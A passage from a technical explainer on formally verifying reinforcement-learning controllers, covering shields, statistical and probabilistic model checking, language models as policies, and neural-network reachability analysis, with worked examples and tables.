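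Of the 50 MoCReL cases, 41 passed. The number of machines was a poor guide to which ones. Both of the published cases with two wheel loaders and four trucks passed, after 13 and 65 minutes of learning, while a case with one of each failed. What made a bigger difference was whether the tasks took a fixed or an uncertain amount of time. The following cases all have one wheel loader, two trucks of the same capacity and two crushers:

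| Chargers | Task times | Training runs | Learning time | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 500 | 68 seconds | Passed |
| 1 | Uncertain | 5,000 | 410 seconds | Passed |
| 2 | Fixed | 500 | 80 seconds | Passed |
| 2 | Uncertain | 2,000 | 270 seconds | Passed |
| 2 | Uncertain | 100,000 | 3.5 hours | Failed |

Uncertain durations make a problem harder to check because they let events happen in different orders. Six machines that start tasks with fixed, different durations will finish in one order, but if the durations are uncertain and their ranges overlap, the machines can finish in any of 720 orders. The strategy needs a good action for each situation that results.

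The last two rows have the same published parameters, yet one case passed after 2,000 runs and the other failed after 100,000. Gu and colleagues generated the models with random values, so the two probably differ in values missing from the results, such as travel times. It is hard to tell in advance whether learning will succeed.

The paper's example of how uncertain times slow the computation is less clear-cut. A case with three machines and uncertain times took almost five hours, while one with four machines and fixed times took less than half an hour. But the trucks in the first case could carry only a third as much, so they had to make more trips.

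### Which order to choose

If UPPAAL can search a model exhaustively in reasonable time, it is better to compute a shield before training. One search then covers every strategy the car might learn. The shield also prevents crashes during training, which hardly matters in a simulator but does matter if learning continues on a real machine.

One objection is that shields and the strategies learned inside them can be enormous. In a cruise-control example from *SOS* (2019), by Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, UPPAAL's output was a list of almost 6 million situations, too long for the small computers inside many vehicles. They turned it into a decision tree with 2,713 nodes that was just as safe and just as good at staying close to the car in front. By accepting a somewhat larger distance, they reduced the tree to 1,247 nodes. To do this, they simplified the shield only by removing permitted actions,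 then learned a new strategy inside it. Simplifying the learned strategy itself could have made it unsafe, because it has only one action per situation and a shorter tree might replace that action with a bad one.

The main argument for learning first is that it can work on models too big for exhaustive search. With six machines in the quarry, learning produced a strategy that the checker confirmed, while the search produced none. Engineers can also check a strategy from any learning program, provided the checker can read it. If someone adds a requirement, the existing strategy may already meet it. With a shield, a new safety requirement means a new search and usually new training.

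However, hours of learning can produce a strategy that fails the check, as in the last row of the table, and the failure doesn't show whether a correct strategy exists. The best precaution is to start with the exhaustive search and give it a time limit. This would have taken at most half a minute in the CommonUppRoad scenarios and saved more than half an hour in the two-machine quarry. If the search runs out of time, little time has been wasted, and the natural next step is to learn a strategy and then check it.

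### Approximate shields for continuous motion

An exhaustive search needs a finite number of states, but position and speed change continuously. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that divides each variable's range into intervals, which turns the state space into a grid of cells. The tool then computes a shield that permits the same actions everywhere in a cell. The rule for crossing out states now applies to cells, and one cell leads to another if at least one point in the first can reach the second.

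For complicated motion, no algorithm can decide this exactly. The tool therefore picks evenly spaced points in each cell, simulates every action from each point and records the cells where the simulations end. If the motion is partly random, the tool can repeat each simulation several times. This method is fast, but it can miss transitions. The resulting shield is therefore not sound, because it may permit an action that can lead to a crash.

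Brorholt and colleagues measured how much time this sampling shortcut saves. In their example, a player must occasionally hit a bouncing ball to keep it from coming to rest. A sound method, which over-approximates where each cell can lead, took 41 hours to compute a shield. Sampling took 19 minutes on the same grid, and a player acting at random under the resulting shield had no failures in a million episodes. However, sampling with a coarser grid and only two points per dimension produced a shield that failed.

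A coarse grid can also make a shield too strict. A cell counts as unsafe if even one of its sample points is unsafe, so large cells rule out many safe states. In the cruise-control task, with a grid of about 190,000 cells, the method classified even the starting state as unsafe. With 1.5 million cells, it found a shield in 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of sample points.

*Uppaal Coshy* reports similar times for four other models, from a tenth of a second for a water tank to 24 minutes for a voltage converter. None of the 10,000 simulated runs per shield was unsafe. The paper gives a lower bound on safety of 99.47%, with 99% confidence. This looks like a misprint for 99.947%, because the tool estimated a failure rate of at most 0.053% for the bouncing ball after 10,000 safe runs. Even 99.947% allows about five failures in 10,000 runs, so the evidence for these shields is statistical,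 like a record of crash-free test drives.

The choice of variables can matter more than computing power. For the bouncing ball, the tool needed 1.43 million cells and 218 seconds with a grid of height and speed. When Brorholt and colleagues replaced height with the ball's energy, it needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds. Energy stays constant between bounces, so the ball stays in the same energy interval.

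An approximate shield weakens the case for building safety in first, because the learned strategy still needs a safety check. Brorholt and colleagues suggested in 2023 that formal methods could verify the strategies after training. This would combine the two approaches. The shield would keep most bad actions out of training, and the check would catch what the samples missed. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) presents a method that enlarges a shield with data collected during learning, but accepts the larger version only if it passes a certification test on separate data.

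### Checking one vehicle at a time

Whether safety is built in first or checked after training, verification gets harder as the number of vehicles grows, because the checker has to consider every combination of their states. One way to avoid this is to prove properties of each vehicle separately and then combine the proofs.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, applied compositional shielding to a line of cars. Each car chooses its acceleration once per second and observes only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Every distance must stay between 0 and 200 metres. They first tried to compute a single shield for three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done. At that pace, the full computation would have taken more than two weeks.

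Computing a separate shield for each car fails at first for a different reason. If the car behind hits the middle car, both stop, and the middle car can no longer control its distance to the car in front. The middle car cannot prevent this, so no shield exists for it. The solution is to compute its shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it, which that car's own shield guarantees. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. The next car's shield relies on the last car's guarantee, and so on to the front.

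If two drivers at a junction each assume that the other will give way, both can prove that it is safe to go, and they crash. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this circular reasoning by numbering the cars and letting each rely only on guarantees from cars with lower numbers. They prove that the separate shields, if compatible, then keep the whole line safe without any communication between the cars on the road.

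All the controlled cars in the line face the same task, so the same shield can be reused for each of them. It took 6.5 seconds to compute and was used for a line of ten cars. For a direct comparison, the maximum distance was reduced to 50 metres so that the computation of a single shield covering three cars together could finish. That took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds when the cars were shielded separately.

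The separate shields are stricter because the cars cannot agree on manoeuvres that are safe only if both take part. Someone also has to work out what each car should guarantee, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. These guarantees are fairly obvious for a line of cars, but they may not be at a busy intersection, where every vehicle can get in the way of every other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines shields with contracts between learners.

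### Splitting a journey into stages

A long journey could be divided in a similar way. Gu and colleagues suggest this for CommonUppRoad, where the length of the journey makes the search explode, but leave it to future work. For each stage $k$, one would choose a set of states $I_k$ in which the stage may begin, then check that every run from those states stays safe and reaches $I_{k+1}$. If the last set is the destination, the results together form a proof for the whole journey.

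Suppose again that the computation needed for a search doubles with every time unit. One search over 30 units would then take about 350,000 times as much computation as three searches over ten units each. The real reduction would be smaller, because each stage has to cover a whole set of starting states instead of just one. In UPPAAL, the engineers could cover that set by letting the environment choose the starting state at the beginning of each stage.

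Choosing the sets is the difficult part. For the left turn, the first stage might end with the car at the stop line, moving at walking pace. But the contract also has to cover the other vehicles. If it does not restrict their positions, the check of the turn has to allow for an oncoming car already in the middle of the intersection and too close to avoid. The turn then fails the check, even though the approach would never have led to that situation. If the contract lists every possible position of every vehicle, the sets become so large that much of the benefit of checking the stages separately is lost.

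## What can be shown when the answer is a probability?

An exhaustive check gives a yes or no answer, and for some tasks the answer is always no. In Frozen Lake, a standard test for reinforcement learning, an agent has to cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. It moves in the direction it chose only a third of the time. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, puts the best possible chance of reaching the goal at 82.2%. No strategy can guarantee arrival, but one that succeeds 82% of the time is better than one that succeeds 20% of the time. In other tasks a strategy could pass, but the exhaustive check runs out of time or memory.

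Engineers can find the probability that the car stays safe or reaches its goal, instead of proving that it always does. Statistical model checking estimates this probability from simulated runs, while probabilistic model checking computes it from the probabilities in the model. Both methods need a model that assigns probabilities to everything the car does not control, and errors in those probabilities can make the answer wrong.

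### Estimating the probability from runs

This UPPAAL query estimates the chance that the car reaches its goal within 60 time units under the strategy `reach`:

```
Pr[<=60](<> goal()) under reach
```

UPPAAL simulates the model under the frozen strategy and counts the runs that succeed. If 940 out of 1,000 do, the estimate is 94%. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be from the truth. For $n$ independent runs, a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$,

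$$P\bigl(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep the chance of a larger error below $\delta$, it is enough to run

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

simulations. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the numerator is ln 40, or about 3.689. Dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs.

| Largest error | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99% confidence |
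|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 185 | 265 |
| 1 percentage point | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% adds less than half.

The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a model with a billion states needs no more runs than one with ten, although each run may take longer. The simulator also does not have to store the states it has visited. *Digging for Decision Trees* (Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns, 2024) used simulation for this reason. It modelled an open-pit mine in which a dispatcher sends trucks between shovels and dumping places, and looked for the strategy that moves the most material in a shift. Exact model checking was infeasible even for small mines, because the only exact algorithm for this question divides the shift into many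 short time steps, which multiplies the number of states.

### Why small failure rates stay hard to estimate

An error of 0.01 is too large for estimating crash rates. If the true crash rate is 1 in 10,000, an estimate of 0.5% is within that margin but 50 times too high. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value, the error must be at most 0.00001, for which Hoeffding's formula gives more than 18 billion runs.

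The formula is wasteful here because it has to work for every probability, including those near one half, where results vary the most. A calculation that uses the actual variance gives, for a relative error $r$ at 95% confidence, roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{r^2\,p}$$

With $r = 0.1$, the tester needs 3.8 million runs for a crash rate of 1 in 10,000 and 384 million for 1 in a million. In both cases about 384 runs crash, and the number of crashes determines the precision. If no run crashes, the tester gets only the upper bound of about $3/n$.

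But the tester does not know $p$, and estimating the variance from the same runs can give a very inaccurate interval. The textbook 95% interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. After 1,000 runs without a crash, $\hat p$ and the margin are both zero, so the interval contains only zero. If the true crash rate is 1 in 10,000, about 90% of 1,000-run tests end without a crash, so the interval misses the true rate about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

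*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) warns that many tools use statistical methods with higher error rates than stated, and reviews sound alternatives. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that selects the statistical method automatically. The tool works with any environment that uses Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning, and needs no formal model.

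### A neural network on the racetrack

Deep statistical model checking applies the same procedure to a controller that is a neural network. At every step, the simulator passes the current state to the network and carries out the action the network returns. The method was tested on Racetrack, in which a car must cross a grid to the finish line without hitting a wall. In each step the car can raise or lower its speed by one along each axis, but the track is slippery and one change in five has no effect.

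Researchers estimated the car's chance of reaching the goal from every cell of the track, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, and coloured a map with the results. The maps showed weaknesses that the training rewards did not. On one track, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, and the car's chances improved overall, but from an area near the start its chance of reaching the goal fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line had learned only the route along the bottom and could not handle the top. Training from random points worked much better.

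The largest track had almost 150 million states. As the tracks grew, the time per starting cell rose only linearly, and the number of runs hardly rose. Covering every cell still took a lot of computation, and the scaling experiments used more than 158,000 processor hours. Half-trained networks needed the most runs because their results vary a lot. Networks with little training nearly always crash and well-trained ones nearly always reach the goal, so a few runs are enough to estimate their chance of success.

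### Turning a strategy into a Markov chain

Probabilistic model checking calculates probabilities from a model instead of estimating them from sample runs, so it has no sampling error. It starts from a Markov decision process, a model in which every action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. Once a strategy fixes the action in every state, the model becomes a Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them.

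In the toy left turn, suppose the traffic is drawn afresh in each period. With probability 0.7 an oncoming vehicle is near, and the car waits. With probability 0.2 the road is clear, and the car turns and arrives. With probability 0.1 a vehicle is far off, and the car turns in front of it. As before, one in ten of these far-off vehicles is fast enough to hit the car.

| From | To waiting | To turning in front of a vehicle | To arrived | To crashed |
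|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Turning in front of a vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The car never leaves the other two states, "arrived" and "crashed". Let $w$ be the chance of an eventual crash for a waiting car, and $t$ the chance for a car that is turning in front of a vehicle. Then

$$t = 0.1, \qquad w = 0.7\,w + 0.1\,t$$

so $0.3\,w = 0.01$ and $w = 1/30$, or about 3.3%. The decision to turn is only 1% likely to lead to a crash in any given period, but a car that is still waiting faces the same risk again in the next one. The car arrives safely with the remaining probability of 29/30.

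Model checkers such as Storm and PRISM solve the same kind of equations for millions of states. They commonly set every unknown to zero and then repeatedly substitute the current values into the right-hand sides. In the example, the first four rounds give 0, 1%, 1.7% and 2.19% for $w$, and later rounds approach 3.33%. The value after $k$ rounds is also the probability of a crash within $k$ steps, so the same calculation can be used for questions with a deadline. The tool stops after finitely many rounds, so the result has a small numerical error.

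For the pedestrian crossing with a fair coin, the chance $b$ that a waiting car arrives satisfies $b = 0.5\,b + 0.5$. This gives $b = 1$, even though the goal query failed there.

Engineers can ask for the probability itself or compare it with a threshold. In PCTL, a logic for such requirements, they can write

```
P>=0.99 [ !collision U goal ]
```

which means that with a probability of at least 0.99, the car reaches its goal without a collision on the way. The toy car fails, since 29/30 is only 96.7%.

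### Building only the states that the network can reach

A Markov decision process for a realistic task may be too large to build in full. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds only the parts the strategy uses. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the trained network to get its action and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for every new state, then passes the finished Markov chain to Storm. Because the tool needs only the network's outputs, it works for networks of any size and structure.

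These are the sizes for two of their tasks, a taxi that must not run out of fuel and an agent that must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid:

| Task | States with all actions | States under the network | Transitions with all actions | Transitions under the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118.6 million | 29.3 million |
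| Obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359.8 million | 89.2 million |

The taxi never ran out of fuel and completed two jobs with probability 1. On the 10 × 10 grid, the full model was too large for a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, but the Markov chain fitted. Storm computed that the agent would last about 471 steps on average before a collision. Building the chain took 52 minutes, and checking it took less than four minutes. On the 12 × 12 grid, the check failed.

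Fixing the strategy removed 97% of the taxi's states but only 7% of the states on the 10 × 10 grid. The grid's remaining one million states match exactly the number of ways to place an agent and two obstacles on 100 cells, so none of these combinations was eliminated. The check was possible because three quarters of the transitions disappeared.

COOL-MC can also allow more than one action in a state. Suppose the taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish between levels 8, 9 and 10. The tool then allows every action that the network would choose at any of these levels, and Storm computes the best and worst probabilities across those choices.

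Computed probabilities are also useful for comparing strategies, because even small differences are visible without sampling noise. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) removes one input at a time and recomputes the probability of survival to find which patient data matter most to a treatment strategy.

### Strategies that choose at random

Many learning algorithms produce a stochastic strategy, which gives each action a probability and then draws one. The 2022 version of COOL-MC handled these by following only the most probable action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, follow every action with a probability above zero. The chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

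$$P(s,s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s,a,s')$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the strategy chooses action $a$ in $s$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that this action leads to $s'$.

If the toy car turns in front of a far-off vehicle only 40% of the time and otherwise waits, the chance of moving from "waiting" to "turning in front of a vehicle" falls from 0.1 to 0.04, and the chance of staying in "waiting" rises to 0.76. The crash probability halves to 0.004/0.24, or 1/60.

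The two treatments can give opposite results. In a task based on the video game Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall. The probability of ever being hit was 0 if the player always took the most probable action, but 1 under the actual stochastic strategy. This is probably because the strategy occasionally takes a risky action, and even a tiny risk adds up over an unlimited climb. For example, a risk of 0.1% per step amounts to 63% after 1,000 steps.

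Engineers therefore have to check the version of the strategy that they will use. If the finished controller always takes the most probable action, they need the result for that deterministic version, which also takes less computation. In Crazy Climber, checking the deterministic version covered 8,192 states in under two and a half minutes, while checking the stochastic version covered 40,960 states in 22 minutes.

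### Combining trials with a model

Engineers can also use both approaches on the same controller. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) propose AMLAS-RL, a procedure for collecting evidence that a learned controller is safe. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its destination before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions. It may hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions and spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

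A verification team, separate from the developers, writes a test plan that the developers cannot see. Under this plan, the team runs 500 trials with everything placed at random and 250 in which the vehicle starts 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It runs another 5,000 trials to estimate the transition probabilities of a simplified Markov chain, then checks the chain with PRISM. The chain's states include only the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones.

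| | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps | 17.5 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but not when it starts near the obstacle. They advise the team to revise its training and test plans. The trials near the obstacle were worthwhile because random placement would rarely start the vehicle there.

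But the figures for reaching the destination are too close to 60% to support either conclusion. Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of 6.1 percentage points for 500 trials and 8.6 for 250, both at 95% confidence. The collision result is better supported, because a method suited to small probabilities puts the rate in the random trials below 8%. The time in unsafe zones averages 15.5 steps, which does not rule out single missions with far more than 20.

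PRISM computes the probability correctly for the chain it receives, but the result is less exact than it looks because the chain's transition probabilities are estimates from trials. The simplification adds another error if vehicles in the same simplified state have different chances of success, for example because one is driving towards the obstacle and the other away from it. The same problem arises in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021), where an agent has to avoid a moving adversary, because the states of the Markov chain record the agent's position but not the adversary's.

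A formula can also contain a mistake. The queries in the published AMLAS-RL plan swap the codes for arriving and colliding. As written, the first query requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the error is probably only in the text.

### Language models as strategies

Since COOL-MC needs only an action for each state, the strategy can be a large language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state in a prompt, ask the model for an action and build the Markov chain from the answers. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always produces the same answer, so the result does not cover a model that samples its answers at random when in use.

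Of the five small open models tested on Frozen Lake, four fell into the water with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, a version of Mistral, never fell in, but it also never reached the goal, because it could reach only four cells and the goal is six moves from the start. Generating the answers took most of the time. One model that reasons before it answers needed more than four hours for a chain of 17 states.

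Much stronger language models have appeared since, and Gross used two of them in 2026. In this approach, the language model writes the weights of a small neural network instead of choosing actions itself, and the network is never trained. Storm then checks the network. If the network fails, the language model receives the computed probability and examples of the network's decisions, and edits the weights. In 18 runs on three tasks, every network reached the best possible probability at the first check. The tasks were small, with at most 14,551 states.

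A test with a harder requirement showed why the check has to cover whole runs. A taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger while it had fewer than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but met the requirement with probability 1, because none of its mistakes were in states that affected the outcome. The language model then corrected the network with a list of optimal actions. This raised the share of optimal choices to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One wrong action is enough to cause such a drop if every run passes through the state where it occurs. After one round of feedback from Storm, the probability returned to 1.

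Gross also checked the six networks written to complete two taxi jobs on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. All six had passed the two-job check, which ends when the second job is done and so does not cover later states.

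## How are neural-network controllers checked?

In the previous section's grid tasks, COOL-MC could run the network once in every state it reached because the number of states was finite. A score table is just as easy to check, since each state's row shows the best action. But a driving network usually receives continuous measurements, such as distance and speed, whose values can't all be listed. Even if each input is a 32-bit number, four inputs have about 10³⁸ possible combinations.

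Running the network on a large sample of inputs leaves gaps, so a verifier has to cover a whole region of inputs at once. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes a network that replaces a score table for aircraft collision avoidance to save memory. A plot of the network's advice shows only finitely many points, and the network could give different advice between them, even where one instruction seems to fill an unbroken region.

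A neural-network controller can be checked because the network is a long formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds up the results and a constant. Many networks then apply the function $\max(0,z)$, known as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Each layer of neurons passes its outputs to the next, and the last layer gives a score for every action.

### One decision or a whole journey

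Marzari and colleagues distinguish between checking a single decision and checking everything that follows from it. In their example, a robot measures distances with a laser scanner and can go forward, left or right. A one-step check takes a region of inputs, such as all noisy readings that an obstacle directly ahead could produce, and determines whether the network chooses "forward" for any of them. A closed-loop check determines whether any trajectory from a given set of starting states reaches a collision, so it also needs a model of how the robot moves.

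A network can pass a one-step check and still fail a check of the whole drive. Suppose the car approaching the parked lorry always brakes when it has at most two free cells ahead. The network passes a one-step check of that rule. But at speed 4 the car needs six cells to stop, so if it starts braking with only two left, it hits the lorry.

A network can also fail the one-step check without any effect on how the robot drives. For example, it may choose "forward" in front of an obstacle in a state that the robot never reaches.

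A one-step check can verify the closed-loop system if the rule the network is checked against, here a shield, already takes the future into account. The car never leaves the states the shield covers if the network chooses a permitted action in each of them. This check requires computing the shield first.

### Checking a single decision

Consider a very small network. Its input $x$ is the sideways position of an obstacle, from 1 metre left of the robot's path ($x=-1$) to 1 metre right of it ($x=1$). It has two neurons:

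$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x)$$

The score for "forward" is $h_1 + h_2$, and the score for "turn" is always 1.5. The robot should turn for every $x$ in the range.

A constraint solver searches for a violation, here an $x$ between −1 and 1 with $h_1 + h_2 \ge 1.5$. Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, which gives four cases. If only the first neuron is active, the sum is $x$, so a violation requires $x \ge 1.5$. If only the second is active, it requires $x \le -1.5$. In the other two cases the sum is zero. None of these cases allows a violation within the range, so the robot always turns. If the range extended to 2 metres on each side, the solver could return $x = 1.8$ as a counterexample.

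A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out most of them in large groups, but the problem is NP-hard, and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Bound propagation avoids the cases by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

| Range of $x$ | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Computed score for "forward" | Verdict |
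|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Undecided |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Always turns |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Always turns |

The first row is undecided because the computed score can exceed 1.5, although the true score never exceeds 1. A score of 2 would need both neurons to output 1, which would require the same obstacle to be a metre to the left and a metre to the right at once. The calculation includes this impossible case because it treats the two neurons' ranges as independent. Splitting the input range in the middle solves the problem, and the last two rows together prove the property.

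Many verifiers also use linear relaxation, which bounds each neuron by a linear function of the input. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $h_1$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds these bounds, $x$ cancels out and the sum is at most 1, so it doesn't need a split.

A region of inputs is proved safe if the computed range of outputs does not overlap the unsafe outputs. If the whole range is unsafe, every input in the region is a violation. Marzari and colleagues give only the second test in their formal definition, but verifiers need both. If neither test applies, the verifier splits the region again, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially. In Marzari and colleagues' comparison on control tasks, bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties increased. Solvers are still useful for debugging because they return a specific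 input that leads to an unsafe output.

### Mapping the unsafe inputs

Engineers who want to repair a network need to know where it fails, and a single counterexample shows only one such place. Some tools therefore try to map the whole set of inputs for which the network chooses a forbidden action. This is harder than finding one violation. The survey gives these figures for an aircraft collision-avoidance network (VCAS) and for a second task called Dubin's rejoin:

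| Task | Method | Share of the unsafe region mapped | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 10.9 minutes |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

RF-ProVe is faster because it uses sampling and accepts a small error. A map with 90% coverage is good enough for choosing where to train more, but it does not prove that the unmarked inputs are safe, because it misses a tenth of the unsafe region. The maps also describe only single decisions, so they do not show whether the vehicle ever enters the marked region.

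### Enclosing every possible journey

For a closed-loop check, the verifier starts with a set $S_0$ of possible starting states. If $\pi(s)$ is the network's action in state $s$, and $f$ describes how the vehicle moves, the states after the next step are

$$S_{i+1} = \{\, f(s, \pi(s)) \mid s \in S_i \,\}$$

These sets soon become too complicated to compute exactly, so the verifier encloses $S_0$ in a simple shape, such as a box like those König and colleagues used for decision trees. At each step, it passes the shape through the network to get a range of actions, applies the equations of motion to the shape and that range, and encloses the result in a new shape. These shapes usually also contain states that the car cannot reach.

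The extra states can pile up quickly. Suppose a car drives along a straight lane, and its centre has to stay within 0.85 metres of the middle. It starts at most 0.2 metres off, and in each step the network moves it back by half its offset. The offset $x$ therefore becomes $x - 0.5x$. A verifier that works with separate ranges for the offset and the correction gets something very different:

| Step | True largest offset | With separate ranges | With the link kept |
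|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.30 m | 0.15 m |
| 2 | 0.05 m | 0.45 m | 0.13 m |
| 3 | 0.03 m | 0.68 m | 0.11 m |
| 4 | 0.01 m | 1.01 m | 0.11 m |

At step 4 the separate ranges raise a false alarm by showing the car leaving its lane, although the real car is almost exactly in the middle. The calculation combines an offset to the right with a correction to the right, which the network makes only when the car is on the left. Each step therefore multiplies the range by 1.5 instead of halving it.

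In the last column, the verifier replaces the network with a simple approximation, "half the offset, give or take 5 centimetres". The correction stays linked to the offset, so the two largely cancel, and the possible error adds only 5 centimetres per step. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that early tools produced enclosures of the first sort, which grew rapidly. Later tools, such as Sherlock, approximated the network by a polynomial to keep the link to the state.

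The shape of the enclosure also matters. If the motion turns a square of states by 45 degrees, an upright box around it has to be 1.41 times as wide. After ten such turns, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, a growth known as the wrapping effect. Zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with parallel opposite sides, can turn with the states. But König and colleagues point out that zonotopes suit decision trees less well than boxes do. When a tree's boundary cuts through a zonotope, the pieces are usually no longer zonotopes and need new enclosures, whereas a box splits into smaller boxes. The team used boxes for the pole on the cart and zonotopes for the car in the valley.

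Such a proof may cover only a small part of a run, even when the controller has a high training score. One of König and colleagues' pole-balancing controllers had a nearly maximal score, but the verifier could prove it safe for only 27 of the 200 steps.

### What the enclosure must show

A proof that the car avoids a collision requires that no enclosure overlap the unsafe states at any step. An overlap may mean that the car can reach an unsafe state, or it may come only from the extra states in the enclosure, which the car cannot reach.

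Proving that the car reaches its goal requires the whole enclosure to lie inside the goal region at some step. A partial overlap is not enough, because some of the car's possible states may still be outside. It does not even prove that the car can reach the goal, since the part inside may contain only states that never occur. König and colleagues let different boxes of the enclosure arrive at different times. Their verifier drops a box once it lies entirely inside the goal and keeps following the rest. The proof succeeds if no boxes are left at the time limit.

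The two conditions correspond to the safety query and the goal query, but they normally cover only a fixed number of steps. Sometimes a short calculation covers all future steps. In the lane example with the link kept, every car that starts within 0.2 metres of the middle is within 0.15 metres of it after one step. This is still inside the starting range, so the same argument applies to every later step and the car never leaves that range.

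### What current tools can prove

According to a survey by Marzari and colleagues, closed-loop checking has no standardised benchmarks, which makes methods hard to compare. A yearly competition on neural-network control, part of the ARCH workshop, partly fills this gap with a shared set of test problems. In the newest results, reported in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), four tools ran on the same hardware and attempted 12 problems. However, many of the competition's controllers learned by imitating another controller instead of by reinforcement learning, and the requirements are still in plain text files because no standard format exists.

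Some of the results are for tasks similar to those in earlier sections. In the car-following task, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the network has to keep a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. In the navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle and be in its goal region after 6 seconds. A quadrotor has to reach a certain height and stay there, and a spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit as it approaches another craft.

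| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 3.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 6.9 minutes | 2.2 minutes | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 seconds | 22.5 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 33 seconds | 58 minutes | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The fourth tool, immrax, verified the car-following controller in 0.1 seconds, but for a network that reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which is a different problem. On a pendulum-balancing task, the other three tools proved the controller correct, while immrax found a violation in the continuous version.

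The navigation rows show that the training method can make a network much easier to verify. Both networks have the same size and task, but robust training updated the weights using whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting region into 640 pieces for the ordinary network and only 25 for the robust one.

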